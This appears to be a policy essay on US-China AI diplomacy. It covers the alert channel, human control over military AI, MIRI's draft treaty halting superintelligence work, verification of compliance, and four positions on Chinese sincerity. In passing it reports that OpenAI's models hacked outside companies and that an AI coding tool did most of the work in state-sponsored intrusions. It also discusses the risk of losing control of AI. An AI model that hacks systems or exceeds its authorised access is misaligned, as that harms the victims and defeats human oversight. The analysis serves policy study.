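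The September agreement leaves both governments a lot of room to stay silent. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify an alert or what each side would have to tell the other. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. A government can hardly violate a duty this vague, so the other side could infer little from a clean record. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that both governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, and describes China's one-page statement as light on details.

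Keeping powerful AI away from terrorists and criminals looks like another promise that both governments would keep anyway. Brookings reports that after the May summit, Bessent said the two governments would "set up a protocol" on best practices for this purpose. Neither wants its companies' best models stolen, and each benefits from good security even if the other neglects it.

American and Chinese interests diverge over open-source models. Almost all of China's models are open-source, so anyone can download one, change it and use it without the developer's knowledge, which makes it very hard for the developer to keep any safeguards in place. Open release spreads Chinese technology around the world, while some of the harm falls on foreigners. Bessent complained in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models. If the victims are mostly American, China has less reason to withhold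 such models. But Washington is badly placed to object because it also encourages American companies to release open models. Brookings warns that Beijing would see pressure over open models as an attempt to hold back its industry.

Inspectors would easily notice a forbidden release of an open model, because releases are public, but nobody could recall the copies. The detection probability counts only violations found early enough to respond, so it could be close to zero even if everyone knew about the release within an hour. An agreement on open models would therefore need checks before release, which are much harder.

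### Humans in command

In Lima in 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Society, writing before the new dialogue began, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. Foreigners can't verify it, because nuclear command procedures are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

Brookings argues that the United States and China each already favored human control over the use of nuclear weapons for their own reasons, and that neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Before the Lima statement, they negotiated when and where to announce this policy, not whether to follow it. A leader has little to gain from letting software start a nuclear war. The temptation would grow if a government feared that a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they gave an order, because automatic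 retaliation would then seem to guarantee a response. The Lima statement is fairly safe as long as neither government is that afraid.

Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, according to Bessent. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) carries a Reuters report of an interview in which Bessent listed the understanding among the trip's major achievements. He variously said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and that nobody should launch a "major military operation" without a human.

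The understanding could be read narrowly, as requiring a human decision to start a major operation, or broadly, as requiring one for every military decision. A government planning a major operation usually has days or weeks to think, so the narrow requirement would barely constrain it, and the understanding would resemble the Lima statement. The broad requirement would be a serious military handicap. If hundreds of drones are approaching a ship, for example, software that can fire without waiting for an officer may save the ship. Both armed forces would therefore have a strong reason to break the broad version, and neither could detect the other's violations.

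Even an inspector in the command post might learn little. An officer who takes two seconds to approve whatever the software recommends is involved in the decision but hardly controls it. The armed forces could also change a setting after the inspector left.

China has not publicly described the understanding as Bessent did. In the official Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account mentions no agreement on military AI. Bessent may still be right, since summit accounts often leave things out, but nobody can hold Beijing to a particular wording. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side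 had explained how the arrangement would work.

On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin signed a declaration that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, report that it promised talks on nuclear risks but set no date for them and contained no arms control commitments. Declarations like this require little of their signatories, but verifiable agreements sometimes follow. Croucher (2026) notes in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* that Reagan and Gorbachev had endorsed the same view 41 years earlier. Two years after that endorsement, they signed the INF Treaty, which provided for inspections.

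### Guidelines and tests

Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said that the US and China would use their new dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue involved no commitment to slow AI development. The public results are limited. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes an agreement to establish such guardrails, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" does not appear in Xinhua's account of the meeting or in AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview.

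None of these steps includes verification, as far as the official statements and Bessent's account show. The May and September agreements set up talks and a channel, so there was little to verify. The 2024 and November 2026 understandings concern conduct, so the lack of verification matters more for them.

Brookings recommends keeping the dialogue modest, with specialists regularly exchanging what they know about a short list of dangers, such as cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and errors that could cripple critical infrastructure. It borrows from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment the idea of "parallel" action, in which neither side adopts a safety measure only because the other agrees to do the same. A company that learns a better way to keep its model from helping with bioweapons has a reason to use it even if its Chinese or American rivals don't. Outsiders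 can read the resulting guidelines but can't easily tell whether companies follow them. This is tolerable if following them takes little time or money. In a close race, even a month of extra safety work may put a company at a serious disadvantage, and companies will be tempted to skip it.

Others want more from the talks. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that put some constraints on Chinese development and modest ones on American capabilities. The analyst Paul Triolo thinks the governments could define red lines for cyber operations, biosecurity and military escalation. Brookings says red lines and limits on releases might come later, once the two countries have rebuilt a minimum of trust. Dong argues for roughly the opposite order, with verification mechanisms coming before trust. Their disagreement matters a great deal for any agreement that would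 make a country give up an advantage, but less for hotlines and guidelines, which need little trust or verification.

Exchanging test methods commits nobody to using them, whereas a binding rule requiring tests before release would make a developer hold back a product that failed. A government that doesn't share the concern behind the rule may accept a weak test, and as with other limits on what models can do, foreigners would have difficulty noticing. If other countries refused models without credible tests, the wish to sell abroad could partly replace that concern, but it wouldn't affect a model that its owner never meant to sell.

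A rule about releases also does not restrict unreleased models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in software. It said it would not release the model to the public, but would let selected organisations use it to strengthen their defences. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access. None was Chinese, and Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access. Under a rule that covered only releases, an American could be right to see this as responsible restraint, undertaken with no promise from Beijing, and a Chinese official could be right to see it as a country keeping a powerful cyber tool for itself and its friends.

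Washington's own attitude is another obstacle to binding rules. When Trump agreed to the alert channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After Shenzhen, Bessent still argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. That position leaves room for a hotline but is hard to reconcile with a cap on training.

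### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, is far more demanding than anything the two governments have discussed in public. Barnett and Abeyta describe a coalition under an executive council that would begin with the United States and China and could add other states later. The agreement would stop work towards superintelligence until the technology could be made safe, which might take decades.

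Nobody knows how large a training run has to be before the result is dangerous, so MIRI set its cap low, at 10²⁴ FLOP, and would let the parties change it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the computing the cap allows, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about five times. People could keep using existing models considered safe, but developers could not train new ones on that scale.

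To enforce the cap, the coalition would first have to find the world's AI chips. Governments would combine mandatory reporting with the intelligence work and inspections described earlier, then move all but the smallest groups of chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, because MIRI thinks reliable checks probably require it. Security features in the chips might later reduce the number of inspections and allow more uses. The United States and China would each also gather their own evidence, so neither would have to accept the coalition's word about the other.

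The cap would not last long if research on algorithms continued, so governments would also ban work that brings superintelligence closer. Interviews with researchers, protection for whistleblowers and other methods would help expose violations.

MIRI also wants the agreement to cover the whole world. It estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment, and pressure holdouts with sanctions and visa bans. If these measures failed, it could disrupt a project to build superintelligence, using force as a last resort.

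MIRI admits that its plan has serious drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of AI, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the agreement could create some routes to authoritarian power. MIRI accepts these drawbacks because it considers even a 10% chance of extinction intolerable. It also says that the political will for the agreement does not yet exist, and proposes building up to the agreement in stages.

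Fear of losing control of AI gives a government such as China's a reason to give up its own secret research for decades, because a system nobody can control is dangerous whoever builds it. Barnett and Abeyta point out that a halt would also reduce the risks of war, misuse and mass unemployment, so some people might support it without that fear. But each of these other worries has a less demanding remedy. A government can slow the use of AI in offices to protect jobs, or guard its models against terrorists, without giving up its secret research.

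The paper's discussion of holdouts seems to recognise this. It predicts that a "very ASI-concerned coalition" led by the two powers could bring other countries in or suppress their projects. (ASI is artificial superintelligence.) If China joined mainly to slow America down, it would have little reason to sanction a friendly country whose AI project threatened nobody's lead. Good inspection could make up for much of this indifference on chip limits inside China, but not on the research ban or enforcement abroad.

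### When nobody can check a costly promise

Sincerity matters most when a government promises to give up a lot and nobody can check whether it has. A ban on research that looks promising comes close to this, as does the broad version of the Shenzhen understanding. A government that doesn't fear detection has to be held back by its own view of the consequences.

The earlier deterrence model can show how much concern this takes. Suppose a government could pursue superintelligence in secret with no chance of being caught. Let G be its gain if the project goes well and V the value of staying in a working agreement, as before. Let r be the probability, in its leaders' view, that the project ends in ruin, and R what they would lose if it did. The project is worth (1 − r)G − rR to them on average, so they keep the promise if:

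r > (G − V) / (G + R)

This condition has the same form as the one for deterring a cheat, except that the chance of ruin replaces the chance of detection and the loss from ruin replaces the punishment. The table applies it with V set to 20 and invented values for the other variables.

| Gain if the secret project goes well | Chance of ruin needed if ruin counts as a loss of 100 | Chance of ruin needed if ruin counts as a loss of 1,000 |
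|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8% | 1% |
| 100 | 40% | 7% |
| 400 | 76% | 27% |

Barnett and Abeyta report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%. Leaders who thought their own project carried that risk would keep the promise in three of the six cases. They would break it in both cases where they expected a decisive advantage, even if they were sincere about the danger. So Washington would need to know whether Chinese leaders were worried enough to outweigh what they hoped to gain. Inspectors can't measure that, and leaders could give the same speech about the danger whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

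Mutual suspicion raises the requirement further. If the leaders thought there was a one-in-four chance that the other side was cheating, V would fall from 20 to −10, as in the earlier example, and the figures in the middle row would rise from 40% to 55% and from 7% to 10%. This problem is likely to be common with promises of this kind, since neither side can reassure the other by allowing inspections.

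Negotiators can sometimes replace a promise that depends on sincerity with one that inspectors can check, such as a cap on training in place of a ban on dangerous models. They can also narrow a promise to make it easier to keep, for example by requiring a human decision before a major attack but letting ships defend themselves automatically. Neither approach helps much with research into better algorithms, because the work may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

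The companies already in the race show that concern about AI may achieve little when nobody can count on others to stop. Elon Musk has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation, but he runs a company that builds it. Barnett and Abeyta note that Musk has indicated he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. A Chinese or American leader who sincerely feared superintelligence could reason in the same way if they suspected that the other country's scientists were still working on it.

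## How readings of Chinese concern shape verdicts on agreements

Nobody in Washington can measure how much Chinese leaders fear superintelligence, so people who recommend for or against an agreement rely on their own reading of China and a judgement, sometimes unstated, about how well inspectors could detect cheating. Most published arguments take one of four positions. Some writers expect China to cheat and get away with it. Others think verification makes Chinese leaders' beliefs secondary. A third group treats Chinese concern as real enough to build on, and a fourth relies on American leverage to get China to accept an agreement whatever its leaders believe.

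### Expecting Beijing to cheat

Dodge and Hochberg think the United States and China want incompatible world orders, and that AI gives each country more power to get the one it wants. They think no treaty can remove that disagreement, so they expect states to undermine any agreement that really restricts them. As they see it, Beijing favours AI arms control because only American companies would have to obey it. They don't discuss whether Chinese leaders might also be afraid of AI.

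Dodge and Hochberg's most telling evidence is China's conduct. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool to attack about 30 organisations. The AI did 80% to 90% of the work, and about four of the intrusions succeeded. Less than four months earlier China's premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Dodge and Hochberg see as a way for Beijing to set the rules.

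They also call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, because one model can do both harmless and harmful work and companies keep their models secret. According to a footnote, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, and the authors edited it.

Dodge and Hochberg also fear that an international AI body would spread what it was supposed to contain, as nuclear cooperation did. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed sharing nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes through what became the International Atomic Energy Agency. Some of the technology and trained people ended up in weapons programmes.

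They conclude that the chance of any treaty limiting the most advanced work in autocracies is "essentially zero". They argue that the United States should instead deny China chips, cloud access, software and talent, and develop AI as fast as it can.

The difference in enforcement is their best argument, and it doesn't depend on Chinese leaders being unusually dishonest. Even if both governments were equally tempted to cheat, an American president would have to get a secret project past company lawyers, courts and journalists.

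But Dodge and Hochberg say little about how their own policy would make AI safe. They write that AI systems are developing "a mind of their own" and that controlling the spread of the most advanced ones is incredibly important. Denying chips to China would do nothing to stop an American company from losing control of its own model, and going as fast as possible could make that more likely. They also cite estimates that the West's hold on key technologies will last five to ten years. After that, the United States might face a much stronger China with no agreement in place.

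### Treating concern as secondary

Amodo argues for verification without mentioning what Chinese leaders believe. It wants devices that could prove narrow claims, for example that a data centre only runs finished models, or that a training run follows agreed code and data. Each government could then rely on the proof instead of the other's word.

MIRI's position is similar but does not rely on verification alone. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented an early version of MIRI's treaty and said that countries would want to check on each other rather than "take them at their word". But Scher also argued that a government has much less to gain from cheating if it accepts that a superintelligence nobody can control, unlike a nuclear weapon, would kill its owner along with everyone else. This reason to comply works only for people who believe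 in the danger, and Scher acknowledged that AI, unlike nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, is not yet universally seen as dangerous.

If Washington can rely on verification, it doesn't have to be right about whether Xi, or whoever succeeds him, is sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk. But MIRI also wants to ban research, and Scher called verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points. Inspectors can see least there, so the ban needs governments that share MIRI's fears.

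Advocates of verification often cite *Pacing the Frontier*, the open letter that employees of leading AI companies published on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked outside companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident rattled even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who then said "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

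Mowshowitz reproduces the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that society may therefore need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. They do not ask anyone to slow down yet, and the letter does not mention China, verification or trust.

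The signatories express different views in their comments. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the list of signatories on the day of publication, and that copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 names or anonymous entries, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wants "credible, verifiable international coordination", which fits Amodo's position. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants any slowdown to be enforceable and the United States to keep its edge. Michael Thiessen of Google relies more on Chinese attitudes, writing that China "has indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance".

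Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed too. But Willison (2026) reports that around the same time, Amodei warned of authoritarian governments building AI more powerful than America's and called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation.

So the letter is good evidence that many people who build AI want a way to slow it down, but not that they think verification could replace Chinese concern. Someone who distrusts Beijing as much as Amodei does could sign it without contradiction.

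### Starting from Chinese concern

The Center for American Progress published its report in September 2026, shortly before the two governments were due to discuss AI. The report bases its case on the Party's interest in staying in power rather than on altruism. Its main evidence is Xi's speech at the launch of the World AI Cooperation Organization, in which he called for AI that is "always under human control".

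The report also saw a possible basis for talks in a post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which set two conditions. Washington should separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and it should prove that any rules would bind American companies too. The Center for American Progress considered the first condition a sensible starting point. It argued that the United States had already mostly met the second, because the government had restricted releases by Anthropic and OpenAI and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028.

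It recommended five results for the September talks:

1. A hotline for urgent AI safety problems.
2. A shared definition of a "genuine security threat", meaning one that would require slower development.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its next meeting.
4. A joint declaration that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public.
5. A statement by Trump and Xi about the risk of losing control.

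The proposal on research would help even if China were insincere. If American developers published their best methods for controlling AI and Chinese developers published nothing, Chinese models might still become safer, which would benefit Americans. The shared definition depends much more on sincerity, because a government that does not fear losing control has a strong incentive to define the threat so narrowly that it never has to slow down. By November the governments had agreed on the incident channel and a continuing dialogue, the proposals on this list that require the least of either side.

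Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, is more cautious. Sheehan, from whom Brookings borrowed the idea of parallel action, thinks binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably impossible for now, but that the two countries should share some of what they learn about safety. For example, Sheehan says Americans should probably want even an adversary to adopt a technique that would make a model 25% safer and 2% more capable.

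Sheehan calls trust between the two countries "unrealistic and unnecessary", but still thinks Chinese concern about AI risk matters, because making AI safe is a hard, changing problem and a government that works on it only as a concession to a rival will do it badly. Sheehan therefore opposes loosening chip controls in exchange for Chinese promises on safety, and would walk away from the talks if such a trade were all that Chinese officials wanted.

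This is a good argument for caring about sincerity even when inspectors can confirm compliance, since a half-hearted government can run the agreed tests and do nothing more.

Sheehan also suggests a way to judge concern without relying on speeches. American officials can't simply trust their Chinese counterparts' claims to take a risk very seriously. But over many hours of technical discussion, it often becomes clear whether the other side has thought hard about the risk and built anything to deal with it. Sheehan admits that this doesn't guarantee action. It could also mislead, since a government that knows a lot about testing for dangerous cyber abilities may have learned it by trying to build them.

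By contrast, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that the Chinese "don't really believe" in superintelligence. China plans to stay a year or two behind America's best models and win by putting AI to use in factories, robots and weapons. Anyone who expected superintelligence would worry more about coming second, because the leader could reach it first and make the robots irrelevant.

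If that is right, the Center for American Progress may have mistaken worry about ordinary accidents for fear of the danger that a training cap addresses. An argument based on strategy is also harder to dismiss than one based on speeches. But this account rests mostly on personal conversations, and it makes an exception for Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek. A country short of chips might also plan to come second because it can't do better, however much it fears catastrophe.

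Alvin Wang Graylin, a guest on the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, rejects the usual American conclusion that China would keep going if the United States slowed down. He calls this one of the biggest misunderstandings about the two countries.

### Relying on leverage

Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, shares much of Dodge and Hochberg's pessimism. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he argues that Beijing would not negotiate in good faith, that nobody could verify an agreement, and that China would probably break it. His main evidence is the 2024 Geneva talks, where Chinese diplomats complained about export controls.

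Unlike Dodge and Hochberg, McGuire thinks the United States can change this. Tighter export controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. Chinese leaders would then see American AI as a serious threat and might accept limits on Chinese AI in return for even modest limits on American AI. They would keep the agreement because they feared that Washington, with its superior models, would detect violations and retaliate.

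IFP takes a milder view. It says the American advantage in computing power could grow from about tenfold to more than a hundredfold if Washington closed the gaps in its controls, which would add several months to the lead. By an industry estimate, stopping Chinese companies from distilling American models could add about seven more months. In the best case, the lead might exceed two years, giving the United States time to manage the risks and more leverage in negotiations.

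IFP does not say that Chinese beliefs are irrelevant. It wants to develop verification technology and discuss it with China, partly because it expects dangerous AI capabilities to spread until Chinese companies face the same risks as American ones.

The case for leverage is that people bargain when they dislike the alternative. If China expects to lose a race badly, it gains more from ending the race and from keeping an agreement that prevents the race from restarting. In the earlier deterrence model, doubling the loss from getting caught lowered the required detection probability from 0.50 to 0.36.

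However, the same pressure may make Beijing trust Washington less. *MAD problem*, an article on the obstacles to cooperation, cites Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment, who says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century left officials wary of deals that might lock their country into second place. If American pressure led Beijing to believe there was a 25% chance that Washington was secretly breaking the agreement, the required detection probability would rise from 0.36 back to 0.50. At a 40% chance, it would be 0.58, higher than before the pressure began.

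Export controls may also fail to produce a lasting lead. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) looks at CoCom, through which the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. The controls grew over time, which weakened enforcement, and they failed to keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. According to the study, today's controls are similarly leaky and China is better at getting round them. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* adds that American restrictions led China to speed up its drive for self-reliance and won over Chinese companies and researchers who had been less committed to it.

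Leverage also helps only if Washington eventually offers something in exchange. McGuire's plan requires an American government with a two-year lead to accept limits on its own AI. Trump was already reluctant to add guardrails in September, when the lead was only about eight months.

One of McGuire's examples suggests that fear matters. American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, but within nine months of it they had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. McGuire says the crisis gave both sides a visceral sense of responsibility that Chinese leaders have never acquired. If so, shared alarm advanced arms control in a way that years of pressure had not. McGuire sensibly rejects waiting for an AI disaster to have the same effect, but the July hacks may be a small and much less harmful version of one. The Center for American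 Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the hacks.

### Four combinations

The table sorts some of these writers by how they read China and whether they count on verification. Amodo and IFP are missing because they say too little about Chinese beliefs. The Center for American Progress and Sheehan do not assess verification technology in detail, and are placed where they are because neither expects binding limits soon.

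| | Counts on verification | Does not count on verification for now |
|---|---|---|
| **Thinks Chinese concern may be real** | MIRI: negotiate a halt | Center for American Progress and Sheehan: talk, and share safety methods |
| **Doubts Chinese concern or good faith** | The pause supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue: negotiate a monitored pause | Dodge and Hochberg: deny chips and sign nothing. McGuire: deny chips, then negotiate |

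MIRI and Sheehan both think that Chinese officials may take catastrophic AI risk seriously. MIRI wants a treaty that halts the most advanced AI, while Sheehan would treat any binding agreement as a bonus. Much of their disagreement comes from different expectations about what governments can agree on and enforce.

Sheehan, Dodge and Hochberg are all doubtful about binding limits. Sheehan still wants regular talks, because some Chinese officials may really want to solve the problem. Dodge and Hochberg call international AI governance "a diversion at best", because they think Chinese officials want something else.

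MIRI and the pause supporter disagree about China but reach nearly the same conclusion. This is what the strong claim about verification implies, since people who are confident that cheating would be caught don't need to agree on who might cheat. People without that confidence recommend very different things depending on how they read China.

Dodge and Hochberg agree with McGuire about China's intentions and about whether agreements can be verified today, but only McGuire wants an agreement eventually. They disagree about whether pressure can change what China wants.

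People also disagree about how dangerous it would be to have no agreement. Suppose two officials both think there is a 56% chance that China would break a treaty without being caught in time, the figure from the earlier example with weak inspection and little trust. If such a violation had a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe, the treaty would carry about an 11% risk of catastrophe. An official who thinks an open race has a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe would then favor the treaty, while one who puts that chance at 5% would oppose it, even if they agreed on everything about China and verification.

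The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* are a poor guide to how common each view is, because people who disagreed had no way to register their disagreement and the letter included no question about China. Mowshowitz quotes a count in which about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed by the evening of publication.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project has published personal probabilities for several ways that governments and companies might handle AI, and became more optimistic after the letter. Kokotajlo calls the numbers guesses and says that co-authors have somewhat different ones. Because the forecast is an overall one, it can't separate optimism about Beijing from optimism about Washington.

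### What distrust should change

The two judgements are easier to use when made separately, but people often combine them. Dodge and Hochberg say that verification is almost impossible "against an adversary regime", as if the regime were the main difficulty. But the technical reasons they give would apply to any country. In Canada, too, the same model can write both a legal brief and a fraudulent email, and companies keep secrets.

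Inspectors with a low opinion of Beijing should expect it to try harder to cheat, but that opinion should not change their estimate of what a satellite can see. A cooling plant gives off the same heat whether or not its owner is honest, although a dishonest owner is more likely to build something smaller or put it underground.

How much that extra effort would help depends on the inspectors' tools. Suppose they have a 90% chance of finding a single hidden site with 10,000 chips, and a more determined government spreads the same chips over ten sites. If inspectors have a 5% chance of finding each small site, independently of the others, they have a 40% chance of finding at least one, so spreading the chips out helps the government considerably. If they have a 20% chance of finding each, they have an 89% chance of finding at least one, and the government has gained almost nothing while making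 its training harder to run. To know which case applies, an analyst needs to study satellites and informants rather than the Politburo.

Analysts can also easily count the same suspicion twice. In the earlier formula for the risk of an undetected violation, (1 − s)(1 − p), s is the probability that the government would never cheat, and p is the probability of detecting a violation if it does. Doubts about whether it will cheat should therefore lower s but not p.

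Suppose an analyst sets s at 0.2 and p, the chance that inspectors would catch a serious attempt to cheat, at 0.6. The risk is 32%. If the analyst then cuts p to 0.3 because they consider Beijing dishonest, the risk rises to 56%, even though nothing about the inspectors has changed. The cut would be right only if the analyst had assumed a careless cheater when estimating the original 0.6.

Some verification methods depend on the character of the government, so distrust should lower estimates of how well they would work. Whistleblowing is the clearest case. A government that plans to cheat may also delay inspectors. Satellite images and foreign records of chip sales need much less cooperation, so someone who distrusts China should give them more weight.

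Optimists who trust Beijing can make the opposite mistake by overlooking how much an estimate depends on good behaviour. Scher, for example, hoped that owners of small groups of chips would report them to their governments, since people usually obey the law, but admitted that it would be hard to verify whether China was enforcing such a rule. The simplest safeguard is to estimate p as if the other side would cheat and were good at it, however much one trusts it.

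### Why advocates still quote Chinese officials

MIRI has published a collection of Chinese statements about AI risk, which seems odd if verification makes sincerity unimportant. Astral Codex Ten also discusses Chinese views. It says that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, then points out that China is having its own debate about whether it can put safety first without losing to America.

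Part of the explanation is that Chinese officials' statements answer a different objection. When Bessent said that "the Chinese won't pause", he was predicting that China would refuse an agreement, and inspectors cannot help if no treaty is signed. The campaign group PauseAI, quoted by Astral Codex Ten, replies that China should want a properly enforced treaty that guarantees other countries will stop too. The officials' statements make that reply more believable because they suggest that somebody in Beijing might be willing to negotiate.

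Statements can also be useful when the speaker doesn't mean them. Once Xi has said in public that people must keep control of AI, a Chinese official who is really worried can raise the subject more safely. Astral Codex Ten suggests that American seriousness about safety could similarly give more room to Chinese officials who favour safety. Jeff Klingner of Google, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, thinks coordination becomes possible once people in each country can see that people in the other also want to slow down.

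These are good reasons to quote Chinese officials when arguing about whether talks are worthwhile, but they don't make the quotations evidence that China would keep a promise that can't be verified, such as one to ban research. MIRI's plan includes such a ban, so its readers need to know which of the two claims a quotation supports.

A speech is weak evidence of concern because an unworried government might give the same one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington thinks there is a 50% chance that Chinese leaders are seriously worried, and that 90% of worried governments and 70% of unworried ones would give a speech like Xi's. The speech should raise the estimate only to 56%. Suppose instead that Chinese experts spend several days explaining in detail how they test for loss of control, and that 60% of worried governments but only 15% of unworried ones could do this. The estimate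 should then rise from the same 50% to 80%. Sheehan's technical meetings could therefore give Washington better evidence than a longer list of quotations.
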